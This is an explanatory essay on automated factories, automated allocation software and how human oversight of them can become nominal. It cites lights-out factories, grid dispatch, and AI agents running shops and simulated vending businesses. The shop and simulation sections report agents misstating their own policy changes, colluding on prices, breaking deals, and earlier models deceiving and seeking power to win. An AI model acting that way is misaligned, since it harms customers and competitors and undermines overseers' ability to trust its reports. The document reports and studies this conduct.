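# Automated Production and Allocation, and Human Oversight That Becomes a Formality

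## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Automated production and allocation means using machines and software to make goods and services and to decide who or what receives them. Factories have used robots for decades, and manufacturers and shops have long used software to forecast demand and plan stock. Large language models, which produce text, code and plans in response to written instructions, can now link production and allocation. They can read a supplier's email, operate factory software or choose a robot's next task, so they can pass information between machines that used to need a clerk, a planner or an engineer in the middle.

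In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) conclude from such developments that economic action is spreading across people, AI agents, robots and executable protocols (rules that software carries out by itself). They do not claim that the change is complete. A firm can use an AI tool in one department, or build one into routine work that people still direct, without handing over any decision. The statistics they gather on AI investment, AI adoption and robot numbers do not measure how much decision-making firms have handed over.

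Firms keep people to watch automated systems, and some laws require them to. A more specific worry is that this oversight becomes a formality, and that people then lose control over what factories make and who gets it, while remaining formally in charge under every procedure.

### Robots, analytics and generative models

Robots provide the physical movement in automated production. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes conventional programmed robots as fast and precise, but only where the task and surroundings are fixed in advance. Each new product, layout or exception requires more engineering work. An arm programmed to braze one copper joint also does not respond to changes in demand for the product.

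Analytics is software that uses data to forecast, detect faults or compute the best plan. It might estimate 600 sales next month, flag a bearing close to failure, or find the job sequence with the least idle time. A generative model produces text, code, plans or robot actions, and it can start from messy material such as a complaint or a maintenance log. The coding scheme of the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) similarly separates learned components that turn raw inputs into labels, scores or forecasts from components that summarise, rewrite or generate content, and has a further category for components that recommend decisions. One product may well contain all of these, so the categories describe functions rather than whole machines.

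An agent is a generative model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools or machines. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, describes a simulated factory of six modules. Each module had its own language-model agent, which could call the module's operations, exchange messages with the other agents and receive live updates on the state of the factory. The researchers also tried a single agent for the whole factory, and an arrangement with a central coordinator. The test was small, with nine simulated production challenges, some involving hardware faults that raised no alarm. Every arrangement showed some ability to diagnose faults, although nobody had written instructions for handling them.

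Köhle and colleagues also distinguish two ways of using such a model. Offline, the model writes a fixed production sequence, which an engineer can read and test before any machine moves. Online, it operates live machines and responds to faults as they arise, so an engineer has no finished program to inspect beforehand.

### What changes when they are linked

A fictional heat-pump maker uses a linked system that makes 20,000 decisions a day on purchasing, scheduling, robot work and deliveries. Most are tiny, such as reordering screws, retrying a joint or moving a lorry to a different slot. The system runs day and night, but four supervisors watch it for only one eight-hour shift a day. They can intervene, but its decisions take effect without their approval. Engineers call this having a human *on* the loop, as opposed to a human *in* the loop, who must approve decisions before they take effect.

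One Monday the forecasting software raises next month's expected sales from 600 pumps to 900. In response, an agent compares suppliers' offers and orders 300 more compressors. Based on the compressors' arrival date, the scheduling software moves the larger model of pump to Thursday, which changes the instructions sent to the brazing robots. Meanwhile the delivery software commits the extra pumps to wholesalers.

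Before the machines were linked, a planner read the forecast, a buyer typed the order and a foreman rearranged the week. None of them was responsible for checking the forecast, but any of them might have asked why demand had jumped by half. Linking the machines removes the typing and the waiting, but also these chances to question the forecast.

Suppose the jump came from a sales file that somebody loaded twice. The order is correct for a demand of 900, the schedule is correct for the order, and the robots braze good joints, so an inspector at any single station would find nothing wrong. According to *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the main obstacles to using agents in industry is that existing agents keep poor track of how later operations depend on the physical results of earlier ones, and a local error can spread through the whole workflow. The dependencies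 can also be circular. *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026), a survey of connected robotics, describes factories in which sensing, task allocation and physical work continually adjust to one another. If the heat-pump maker's forecasting software counts pumps promised to wholesalers as demand, next month's forecast will start from an inflated figure.

The supervisors have little time to catch it. The four of them have a combined 115,200 working seconds in a shift, which allows 5.8 seconds for each of the day's decisions if they take no breaks and do nothing else. If the decisions are spread evenly around the clock, about 13,300 of them take effect while all four supervisors are off shift.

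### Production and allocation

Production means making goods and services, including the maintenance and supply they require. These are included because a factory floor without workers does not show that production runs without people if programmers prepare every new job and technicians come in whenever something jams. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) points out that installing robots takes much human effort, mostly in writing software and testing, and that generative AI is only beginning to reduce it.

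Allocation means deciding who or what gets materials, machine time, stock, money or services. It happens inside the factory, when two products need the same brazing station, and outside it, when the firm has 300 pumps and orders for 500. A firm can automate production without automating allocation, or the reverse. Robots might build every pump while a sales manager decides who receives them, or software might assign every delivery while people assemble the pumps.

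Production and allocation decisions also differ in how a person would check them. A pressure test shows whether a joint leaks, but no comparable test shows whether a hospital should get its pumps before a wholesaler who pays more. To question that decision, a supervisor needs some view of what the firm owes to whom. A low rate of production errors is therefore weak evidence that automation allocates well.

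### Oversight: seeing, judging and acting in time

Oversight is a person's ability to see what a system does, to judge it, and to change or stop it in time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from a more institutional definition: supervision of a system by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. Having authority does not guarantee the ability to use it well, so the paper adds four conditions that a person must meet to oversee effectively: causal power (a way of making a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (roughly, wanting to do the job properly).

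Epistemic access consists of seeing and judging, and acting in time is causal power exercised within a time limit. Each can fail without the others, as in the case of the surplus compressors.

The supervisors may never see the order. If their screen shows daily totals and alerts, an order that stays within normal weekly spending will not stand out, and their knowledge of the market and power to cancel will be useless. A more detailed screen would not entirely solve this, because the information on it comes from the system itself. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a robot whose grasping routine reports success while the camera shows the cup still on the shelf.

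The order may also appear on the screen without anyone being able to judge it. Whether 300 compressors are too many depends on the forecast, which depends on the sales file. Tracing that might take an hour and some knowledge of how the firm records its sales. A supervisor with 5.8 seconds can only guess, and rejecting every order that looks odd would soon leave the line short of parts.

Finally, a supervisor may find the duplicated file at nine in the morning and learn that the order became binding at two. The supervisor noticed the error and judged it correctly, but too late to keep the firm from having to buy the compressors. A cancel button is no better if the next planning run reverses the cancellation without telling anyone. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options"; their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default.

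Robots leave even less time. In the design that Grid Robotics proposes, the language model takes between several seconds and forty seconds for each decision, so a separate fast monitor stops the machine when a person steps into its path. For the monitor to act in time on hazards like this one, someone has to write its safety rules in advance.

Supervisors stop a wrong decision only if they see it, judge it correctly and can still reverse it, so the three rates multiply. For example, if they see half of the wrong decisions, judge half of those correctly and can still reverse half of the ones they judged correctly, they stop one in eight. Showing supervisors twice as many decisions helps only if they can also assess and reverse them.

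Some evidence suggests that losing the power to act weakens the other things oversight requires. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those given a meaningful choice, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than a count of crashes prevented.

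Self-control and fitting intentions do not map as neatly onto the three abilities. The other conditions partly cover self-control, since a supervisor whose mind wanders stops seeing. Intentions are separate, because someone whose manager blames them for every stoppage may see the fault, judge it correctly, have a working button and still not press it. The three abilities are therefore necessary, but they do not guarantee that anyone will intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the same four conditions and adds advice from research on work design, partly on the reasoning that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

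How much of each ability an overseer needs depends on the case. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree: a factory robot might need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking and report the problem may be enough. The heat-pump maker could oversee its robots well but have little effective oversight of its purchasing.

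### The argument in five premises

Most of the pieces of the larger worry appear in the production web, a scenario of automated firms trading with one another that Critch set out in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) and that Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, retell. Without the story, it comes to this:

1. Linked systems of robots, analytics and generative models can do most of the work of production and allocation.
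2. Competition rewards firms that check these systems less.
3. The people who still check them miss failures.
4. Formal duties to check do not cure this.
5. Once people depend on such a system, the loss of control is hard to reverse.

If all five hold, people end up with only nominal oversight of systems they can no longer do without. Nominal oversight exists in procedures and records but would not stop a wrong decision. Gondauri and Batiashvili describe the same condition when they warn that oversight is not enough if the human is only a "nominal approver".

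Researchers can already test premises 1, 2 and 3 empirically. For premise 1, they can count how often people have to step in. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes interventions per task or per shift as a standard measure, and finds that company reports on robots in manufacturing do not disclose it. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built around large general-purpose models. They placed 75.0% of the systems at the prototype or early validation stage and found deployment-oriented evidence for 9.1%. Publications may lag behind what firms do in private, so these figures do not settle whether premise 1 is true. For premise 2, researchers could compare firms that check more with firms that check less. For premise 3, they can plant known faults among real cases and see how many the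 reviewers stop.

Premise 4 makes an empirical claim about how a given duty affects behaviour. It also contains a judgement about how many missed failures a society should accept before it calls the duty a failure, which no experiment can determine. Premise 5 is also empirical, but it is a forecast about a degree of dependence that does not yet exist, so the evidence for it has to come from smaller cases and analogy.

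Each premise can fail independently of the others, and each failure narrows the argument in a different way. If the machines keep stalling on exceptions, premise 1 fails, and firms keep skilled people on the floor because they need them. If customers and insurers punish bad output severely enough, premise 2 fails, though a firm might still let its checking decline through neglect. If premise 3 is false, thin staffing matters much less than it seems to. A law that required proof of faults caught, rather than a signature, might make premise 4 false. Without premise 5, the argument covers only wasted compressors and hospitals left waiting, which are serious problems but ones people could notice and correct.

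The argument also needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give all five together about a 33% chance. But the premises are probably not independent. A system that does more of the work correctly gives its supervisors fewer failures to learn from and less reason to stay alert, so premise 3 may be more likely if premise 1 is true.

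## How much of factory work runs without people

Premise 1 is easiest to test in factories, where firms have been trying to do without workers for decades. A "lights-out" or "dark" factory runs with nobody on the floor, so it needs no lighting. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, dates the ambition to the 1980s and finds that the term now covers anything from one machine running overnight to a whole plant running for weeks. Such factories may still have people working off the floor. Siemens, which sells software for these plants, describes staff who oversee them remotely and step in when they receive an alert.

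### FANUC and Philips

The most famous claim concerns FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots build other robots near Mount Fuji. According to La Gaceta, an Argentine newspaper, the factory can run for 30 days without people. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives the same figure and an output of 50 robots a day, but only as "one estimate". Neither account describes an actual month in which the factory ran without people.

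FANUC describes its factories as less automated than the popular picture of a plant without people. Its *Introduction of Factories* mentions unmanned operation only for machining, for "long hours, including nights and weekends", and a weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours. In other FANUC shops, workers assemble spindles and heavy parts alongside robots. A motor-parts factory that the company consolidated in June 2024 comes closer to running without people. *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes machines there that handle everything from supplying materials to shipping, and even some of the set-up work, such as changing the jaws that grip a part in the lathe. But FANUC also improved the ventilation to make the air safe for people, which suggests that people still work there.

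*More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes an open day at which visitors walked past rows of untended machines and stared at the one worker they could see, who seemed to be cleaning or lubricating something. Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, says one FANUC plant has four workers per shift. Both of these outside accounts fit a plant with very few people better than one with none, but neither shows how long the machines can run alone.

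The Philips shaver factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, is the other standard example. La Gaceta and Tilley both put its production staff at nine, against 128 robot arms in La Gaceta's account. Markoff (2012), in *Skilled work, without the worker*, reported from the factory for the *New York Times* and also found 128 arms, but with "several dozen workers per shift", about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China. Neither source for the figure of nine defines it, so perhaps it counts only the people who tend the lines directly. La Gaceta lists their duties as random quality checks, repairs and calibration, and reprogramming the lines whenever Philips launches a new shaver, which is a lot for nine people. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors*, a supplier's case study, gives 1,500 employees and close to eight million shavers a year for the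 whole site, which also houses the company's research and development centre.

### Xiaomi

La Gaceta claims that no human works inside the production area of Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, that robots do everything up to the final packaging, and that a phone comes off the line about every second. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, claimed in 2024 that "100% of the key processes are automated", New Atlas reported.

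Even accounts that rely on Xiaomi contradict the claim that its factory floor is empty of people. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026), which draws on the company's information and photographs, describes people loading components into machines and carrying finished phones to the packaging equipment. Zhakiyanova (2026), who visited for the broadcaster Euronews, reports in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* that the halls were bright and white and that about 220 workers inspect phones and deal with anomalies along a 310-metre line.

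The reported speed has also fallen. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* corrects one phone a second to one every 3.15 seconds, which is equivalent to ten million phones a year. Zhakiyanova gives 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. At that rate, a line running nonstop would make about 5.3 million phones a year, so making ten million would take about two lines.

Xiaomi says its overall automation rate is 81% but doesn't explain what it counts. If it counts production steps, people still do about 38 of the more than 200. *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, Schmidt's account of a tour at the company's invitation, describes one manual step, cleaning camera lenses under a microscope. Technicians also respond whenever the system raises an alarm.

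Schmidt's staffing figures are more informative than the percentage. A conventional line needed 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour, and the new one needs 220 to make 600. If those are the people present at one time, labour per phone has fallen from 90 minutes to 22, a cut of about three quarters, but more than 200 people still work on the line. The comparison is Xiaomi's own, and nobody independent appears to have audited it.

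### Shenyang and Anshan

The newest cases come from *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting 'dark factories'") by 武 and 洪 (2026), reporters for China's state news agency, Xinhua, who visited two sites in the north-east. They arrived at Shenyang Machine Tool at ten at night and saw hardly anyone. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms loaded them. A workshop manager there told them that one worker used to look after one or two machines at most, loading them by hand, and that efficiency has since risen by 50%. The 50% figure comes only from the manager, and the article gives no current headcount. It also mentions software that monitors key areas for open flames and smoking, which suggests that people still enter the building.

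The second site, near Anshan, belongs to the mining arm of the steelmaker Ansteel. Two ball mills grind ore there while robots patrol and sweep. The building is largely empty, but staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away.

Grinding ore is also a kind of work that was automated long ago. Assembly Magazine's *Man vs. Machine* describes an eighteenth-century flour mill in which one person poured in grain, another filled sacks at the far end, and machinery did everything between. Since then, most production without workers has been in similar industries, such as chemicals, food and textiles, where a uniform material flows through fixed equipment. Anshan is therefore weak evidence about whether factories can assemble phones or cars without people.

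### Why stable products go first

Conventional robots need a fixed task in fixed surroundings, and much of the engineering goes into providing both. Fixtures hold the part, feeders turn it the right way round, and gauges catch the few deviations that someone predicted. Singh finds the convincing lights-out results in this setting. A machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run unattended through a night shift, but a change in the product mix or one fixture that drifts out of position can stop it.

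EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a description of a European research project at Drachten, calls the Philips shaver lines there state of the art, fast and efficient. But everything Philips did to keep the process stable also made the lines harder to change. The order of steps cannot vary, the parts can differ only slightly in shape, and each line makes between one and three very similar variants. Adept, a robot supplier, told Assembly Magazine that changing products at the same factory took "just a few minutes" of teaching the system to accept new parts. The two claims may well be compatible, because teaching a camera to recognise a new part is a much smaller job than changing the order in which forty machines put a product together.

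Flexible parts are harder still. A program can store where to grip a steel bracket because its shape is fixed, but a cable's shape depends on how it was packed and last handled. Markoff's 2012 report describes workers threading wires in a highly robotised solar-panel factory, and cites a roboticist who named fitting a hose as something robots still found hard. *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026), from the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, says carmakers have automated everything except installing wiring harnesses and fitting interior parts, which can only mean that some plant somewhere has done so. It also relays a forecast, from research by Gartner and Warburg Research, of a first dark car factory by 2030, though automating those last two jobs would require fundamentally redesigning the cars or the way firms plan their production.

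Repair combines these difficulties. The technician starts without knowing what is wrong, the part may be bent or stuck, and the next fault will probably be different, so an engineer has no fixed sequence to program.

Whether a factory automates a job depends on cost as well as skill. A consultant in Markoff's article described a $250,000 robotic system that replaced two operators earning $50,000 each. The saved wages would pay for the system in two and a half years, which is fine for a product that stays on sale for ten years. A firm that redesigned the product after one year would have recovered only $100,000, and would lose the rest unless it could reuse the equipment. The remaining workers also tend to do the jobs that are hardest to automate. One of Assembly Magazine's interviewees calls eliminating the last 30% of operators "inherently expensive". The magazine also cites a study, now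 several years old, in which people still performed 72% of manufacturing tasks.

### What robot models are meant to add

Generative models that output robot actions are meant to remove the dependence on fixed positions. Such a model takes in camera images, the robot's current joint positions and an instruction such as "plug in the connector". It produces a short movement, then takes in new images and produces the next. Developers train it largely on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, so it can imitate how a person adjusts when a cable lies the wrong way. If this works, engineers will no longer have to foresee every position, and a new product might need some extra demonstrations rather than a rebuilt line.

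A humanoid robot could in principle take over a workstation designed for a person without the firm rearranging the building. Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai have announced plans to use humanoids, according to Vezess, and SlashGear reports that the Chinese battery maker CATL has begun using them on its production lines. But iDNES.cz's *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek*, a Czech news report from April 2026, says that the first practical trials in car plants are starting only this year, and that most humanoid start-ups are spending hundreds of millions of dollars while still far from a mass market.

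Announcements and trials reveal little about how much human help the robots need. A good estimate would need the share of attempts that succeed, the hours worked at normal production speed, and the number of times a person stepped in, all from the same deployment. Grid Robotics found that company reports on manufacturing robots left out the number of interventions. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that comparable global data on robot use and human override do not yet exist. Outsiders therefore have little basis for saying how often a humanoid in a working factory needs human help, even if they have seen a video of one completing a task.

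A success rate on its own can mislead. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time looks impressive in a demonstration, but it would fail 72 times a day if it made one attempt a minute around the clock.

Staffing depends on how many of those failures end in a call for help. A robot that can notice a failed grasp and try again may recover alone, which is one of the better reasons to expect robot models to be useful. But repeated attempts are not independent. A bent connector will probably make the third attempt fail as it did the first, and a clumsy first attempt may have bent it. More jobs are therefore likely to remain unfinished after three attempts than the one in 8,000 expected if each attempt had an independent 95% chance of success.

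### One failure in a thousand

Suppose a line has 40 stations, and each completes one cycle a minute, or 1,440 a day. Together they complete 57,600 cycles a day. If each station needs help once in every 1,000 cycles, a success rate of 99.9%, a person has to step in about 58 times a day, or once every 25 minutes.

Answering the calls takes less than ten hours of work a day at ten minutes each, so one technician on each of three shifts could do it if the calls arrived evenly. They won't, because a drifting fixture or a bad batch of parts produces many calls at once. The stoppages are a bigger problem. If the stations are linked so tightly that one failure halts them all, the line runs for 25 minutes on average and then stops for ten, so it would make about 1,030 products a day instead of 1,440.

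If the technicians went home for an eight-hour night, the linked line would stop at the first failure, after about 25 minutes on average, and would complete about 5% of the night's planned output. If the 40 stations were instead separate machining cells, each working through its own stack of parts, a failure would stop only the cell where it occurred. With the same failure rate, about 62% of the cells would still be running in the morning, and all 40 together would have completed nearly 80% of the planned work. This largely explains why FANUC leaves its machining unmanned at night and has people in its assembly shops.

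Machines must be much more reliable to run unattended for longer. The linked line would have an even chance of getting through one night untouched if each station needed help only about once in 28,000 cycles. For 30 days, it would be once in 2.5 million. Spare stations and stocks of half-finished parts between them would relax these requirements, but they would add some expense and take up floor space.

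The calculation counts only the failures that the system detects. An arm that leaves a connector half seated but records a success makes no call. The defect may turn up at final testing, which is one reason Xiaomi runs so many tests on its phones, or it may reach a customer. A low rate of calls is therefore good news only if somebody has also checked how many faults the system misses.

Premise 1 holds in part for physical work. In machining, bulk processing and some high-volume assembly, linked systems can probably do most of the work already. If Xiaomi's staffing figures are right, a well-funded firm can remove three quarters of the labour from making a fiddly product. The premise is much weaker for short production runs, wiring, changeovers and repair. Robot models might change that, but showing it would require counts of how often people intervene during ordinary shifts, which companies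 rarely publish.

### Who supplies and repairs the empty factory

A factory with nobody inside can still depend on many people, because production includes maintenance and supply. One measure of this dependence is how long a plant would keep going if everyone stopped coming to work, including its suppliers' staff and the people who run the power station. The mills at Anshan would lose their operators at once. FANUC's machining cells might continue through the weekend, until they ran out of material or something jammed.

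Maintenance is the most immediate gap in factory automation. Software can in principle predict a failure and order the repair, but Singh reports that most industrial efforts are still pilots or narrow applications. Many installations display machine data on a dashboard but cannot act on the equipment, so a person has to read the dashboard. Even when software correctly predicts that a bearing will fail, someone still has to replace it.

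Automated factories still depend on inputs from outside. FANUC is unusually self-reliant. It casts, presses, moulds, machines and paints many of its own parts, and its robots help to assemble more robots, but it still needs metal, cutting fluid and electricity from elsewhere. Xiaomi's figure of 22 minutes of labour per phone covers only the phone line and leaves out the people who mine the metals or make the chips and screens. Gondauri and Batiashvili stress that robots are physical machines that stop, fail, need maintenance and consume energy, and they decline to treat industrial robots as full autonomous agents.

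Japanese planners once aimed at something closer to self-sufficiency. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a study, supported by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry from 1973 to 1976, of an unmanned factory that could make about 2,000 different parts. Its goals included "expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction". Ten people were to run it around the clock in place of about 750. That would have eliminated nearly 99% of the jobs, but production would still have stopped sooner or later if the remaining ten stayed at home. People would keep this crude kind of control until machines could also do the repairs and bring in the supplies.

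## How much of buying, scheduling and distribution runs without people

Deciding who gets what requires no physical work, so allocation software avoids most of the difficulties that keep people in factories. It needs accurate records of what is available and where, and a clear definition of a good result. A few industries have had both for decades, and their software allocates goods without generative models.

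### Five minutes on an electricity grid

Storing electricity in bulk is expensive, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. In Australia and much of the United States, a grid operator runs software that sets a target output for each station every five minutes.

The cycle starts when the stations' owners submit bids stating how much they can supply and at what price. Suppose a town needs 500 megawatts. A distant wind farm offers 200 megawatts for nothing, and a gas plant beside it offers 300 at $40 per megawatt-hour. An old plant in the town offers 200 at $90. On price alone, the wind farm and the gas plant would supply all 500 megawatts, for $12,000 an hour.

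The software then applies the limits of the network. The line into the town can safely carry only 400 megawatts, so the old plant has to supply at least 100. If w, g and p are the outputs of the wind farm, the gas plant and the old plant, the software minimises 40g + 90p, subject to w + g + p = 500, w + g ≤ 400 and each plant's own maximum. The cheapest solution takes 200 megawatts from the wind farm, 200 from the gas plant and 100 from the old plant, and costs $17,000 an hour. A real grid has far more plants and lines, and the software also has to account for how fast each plant can change its output and keep some capacity in reserve.

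The same calculation sets the price in each place at the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. That is $90 in the town, where the extra power would have to come from the old plant, and $40 beside the wind farm. The software then sends each plant a new target, which control equipment at many plants carries out automatically. Five minutes later, the cycle starts again.

Nobody approves an ordinary cycle, but people settle much of the outcome beforehand. Regulators cap the bids, and engineers decide how much the line can carry and how much reserve to hold. An engineer who judged 500 megawatts safe would save customers $5,000 an hour and leave the old plant with nothing to sell. Control-room operators can also order a plant to run regardless of its price. If power runs short, they cut off districts according to plans that people drew up in advance, usually sparing hospitals.

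### Forty-nine pots of yoghurt

A supermarket chain's ordering software goes through a similar cycle for each product in each shop. Suppose one shop sells about 40 pots of a yoghurt a day, and today's order has to cover three days. The software forecasts sales of 120. Its forecast for one day is typically off by 10 pots, so its forecast for three days is typically off by about 17 if the daily errors are independent. For a 95% chance of not running out, it adds 1.65 times the three-day error, or 29 pots, which brings the target to 149. The shop has 60 pots and another 40 are on their way, so the software orders 49.

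At the distribution centre, another program adds up the orders. If the shops want 600 pots and the centre has 450, it might give each shop three quarters of its order. Routing software then assigns the pots to a lorry. People still drive the pots to the shops and put them on the shelves.

Many chains let a shop manager change the number before the order goes out, but the system does not need anyone to approve it. People choose the range of products, negotiate with suppliers, plan promotions and set the 95%. Raising it to 99% would add about 12 pots to the target, and more pots would pass their sell-by date unsold. The chain could calculate the percentage from its profit on a sold pot and its loss on a wasted one, but someone would still have to decide whether wasted food matters beyond the money lost.

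The software also depends on records that can be wrong. If thieves have taken 20 of the 60 pots, the software will still order 49 until somebody counts the shelf.

These cycles suit automation because the same decision recurs, only a few actions are permitted, and most mistakes are small and show up quickly. Finding a new supplier or answering a complaint never fitted this pattern. In 2018, Arduengo and Sentis wrote in *The Robot Economy* that robots helped produce goods but took almost no part in buying them. In several experiments since then, researchers have given a language model some money and told it to run a business.

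### Project Vend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began the best documented of these in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers over the office chat. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without telling the agent, played the wholesaler, so the test covered a shopkeeper's decisions but only simulated the supply chain.

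The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused orders for harmful ones. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, so a supervisor who read only the announcement would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

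In the second phase, described in a follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic still gave it no means of paying, so that a person would check every purchase.

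Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. They were ready to sign a type of onion contract that US law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them about the ban.

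Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then tried the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Like many of Anthropic's employees before them, the reporters were trying to trick the agent, so the results are better evidence of how well it resists manipulation than of how it handles ordinary trade.

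### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since begun running premises open to the public. It took a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers. Human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

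After five months, just over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a report from the German trade press, puts revenue and the AI bill at about $20,000 each. These figures imply spending of roughly $60,000 from the budget. Five months' rent and the AI bill would come to $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock and wages. Some costs therefore probably fall outside the budget, which would make the full loss larger than $40,000.

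In August the shop became known for dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Andon Labs prompted the agent to search its memory for policies and reconsider the employee. Luna recommended dismissal, and the lab's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. etailment reports that the lab also had to step in several times over labour law. Andon Labs co-founder Backlund says in World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人* ("AI bosses fire people too") that people always oversee high-stakes decisions. "AI-run" therefore fairly describes the shop's daily ordering and pricing, but not its hardest decisions.

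In its first week of stocking up, Mona, the AI agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the company's account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

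Many new shops with human managers also lose money, and neither experiment has a human-run shop for comparison, so the losses are weak evidence about the agents. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show which decisions the company was unwilling or unable to leave to the software.

### Simulated businesses

Simulations allow fairer comparisons because every model can face the same conditions. Epoch AI describes *Vending-Bench 2*, a test developed by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

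In a version of the simulation reported in August, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

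Higher scores have sometimes come with worse conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models used deception and sought power to win. The company found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8. The model still joined price cartels, but less often, and it scored lower on the benchmark.

*Magentic Marketplace*, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, used AI agents to look for services on behalf of customers and to make offers on behalf of competing businesses. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the most beneficial matches. Results became much worse as the market grew, and every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

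These experiments don't show how common such agents are in ordinary business. Nobody knows how many firms let agents buy and sell without approval because, as with factory robots, there are no comparable worldwide data.

### Could software replace prices?

The supermarket's software relies on prices set by other people's buying and selling. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners could not plan rationally without such prices. If a state owned every factory, he reasoned, nobody would buy or sell steel and machines, so they would have no prices, and planners could not tell which of two production methods used up less value.

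Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could find the prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel, and factory managers would treat it as fixed. They would choose the cheapest way to produce and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. If factories ordered 120 tonnes of steel while the mills made 100, the board would raise the price. If steel piled up, the board would lower it. The board would need to know only whether there was a shortage or a surplus.

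Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) answered that much of the relevant knowledge is about particular times and places and is scattered among people who could never send all of it to a board. A shop manager, for example, knows that the road outside will be closed on Friday. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less without needing to know why. Lange could accept some of this, since his managers would also use what they knew when responding to the posted price. Hayek's later argument, that competition creates some of the knowledge, is harder for Lange to answer. Nobody knows the cheapest way to build a heat pump until competing firms with something to lose have tried several, so data on the costs that Lange's managers were supposed to minimise does not exist beforehand.

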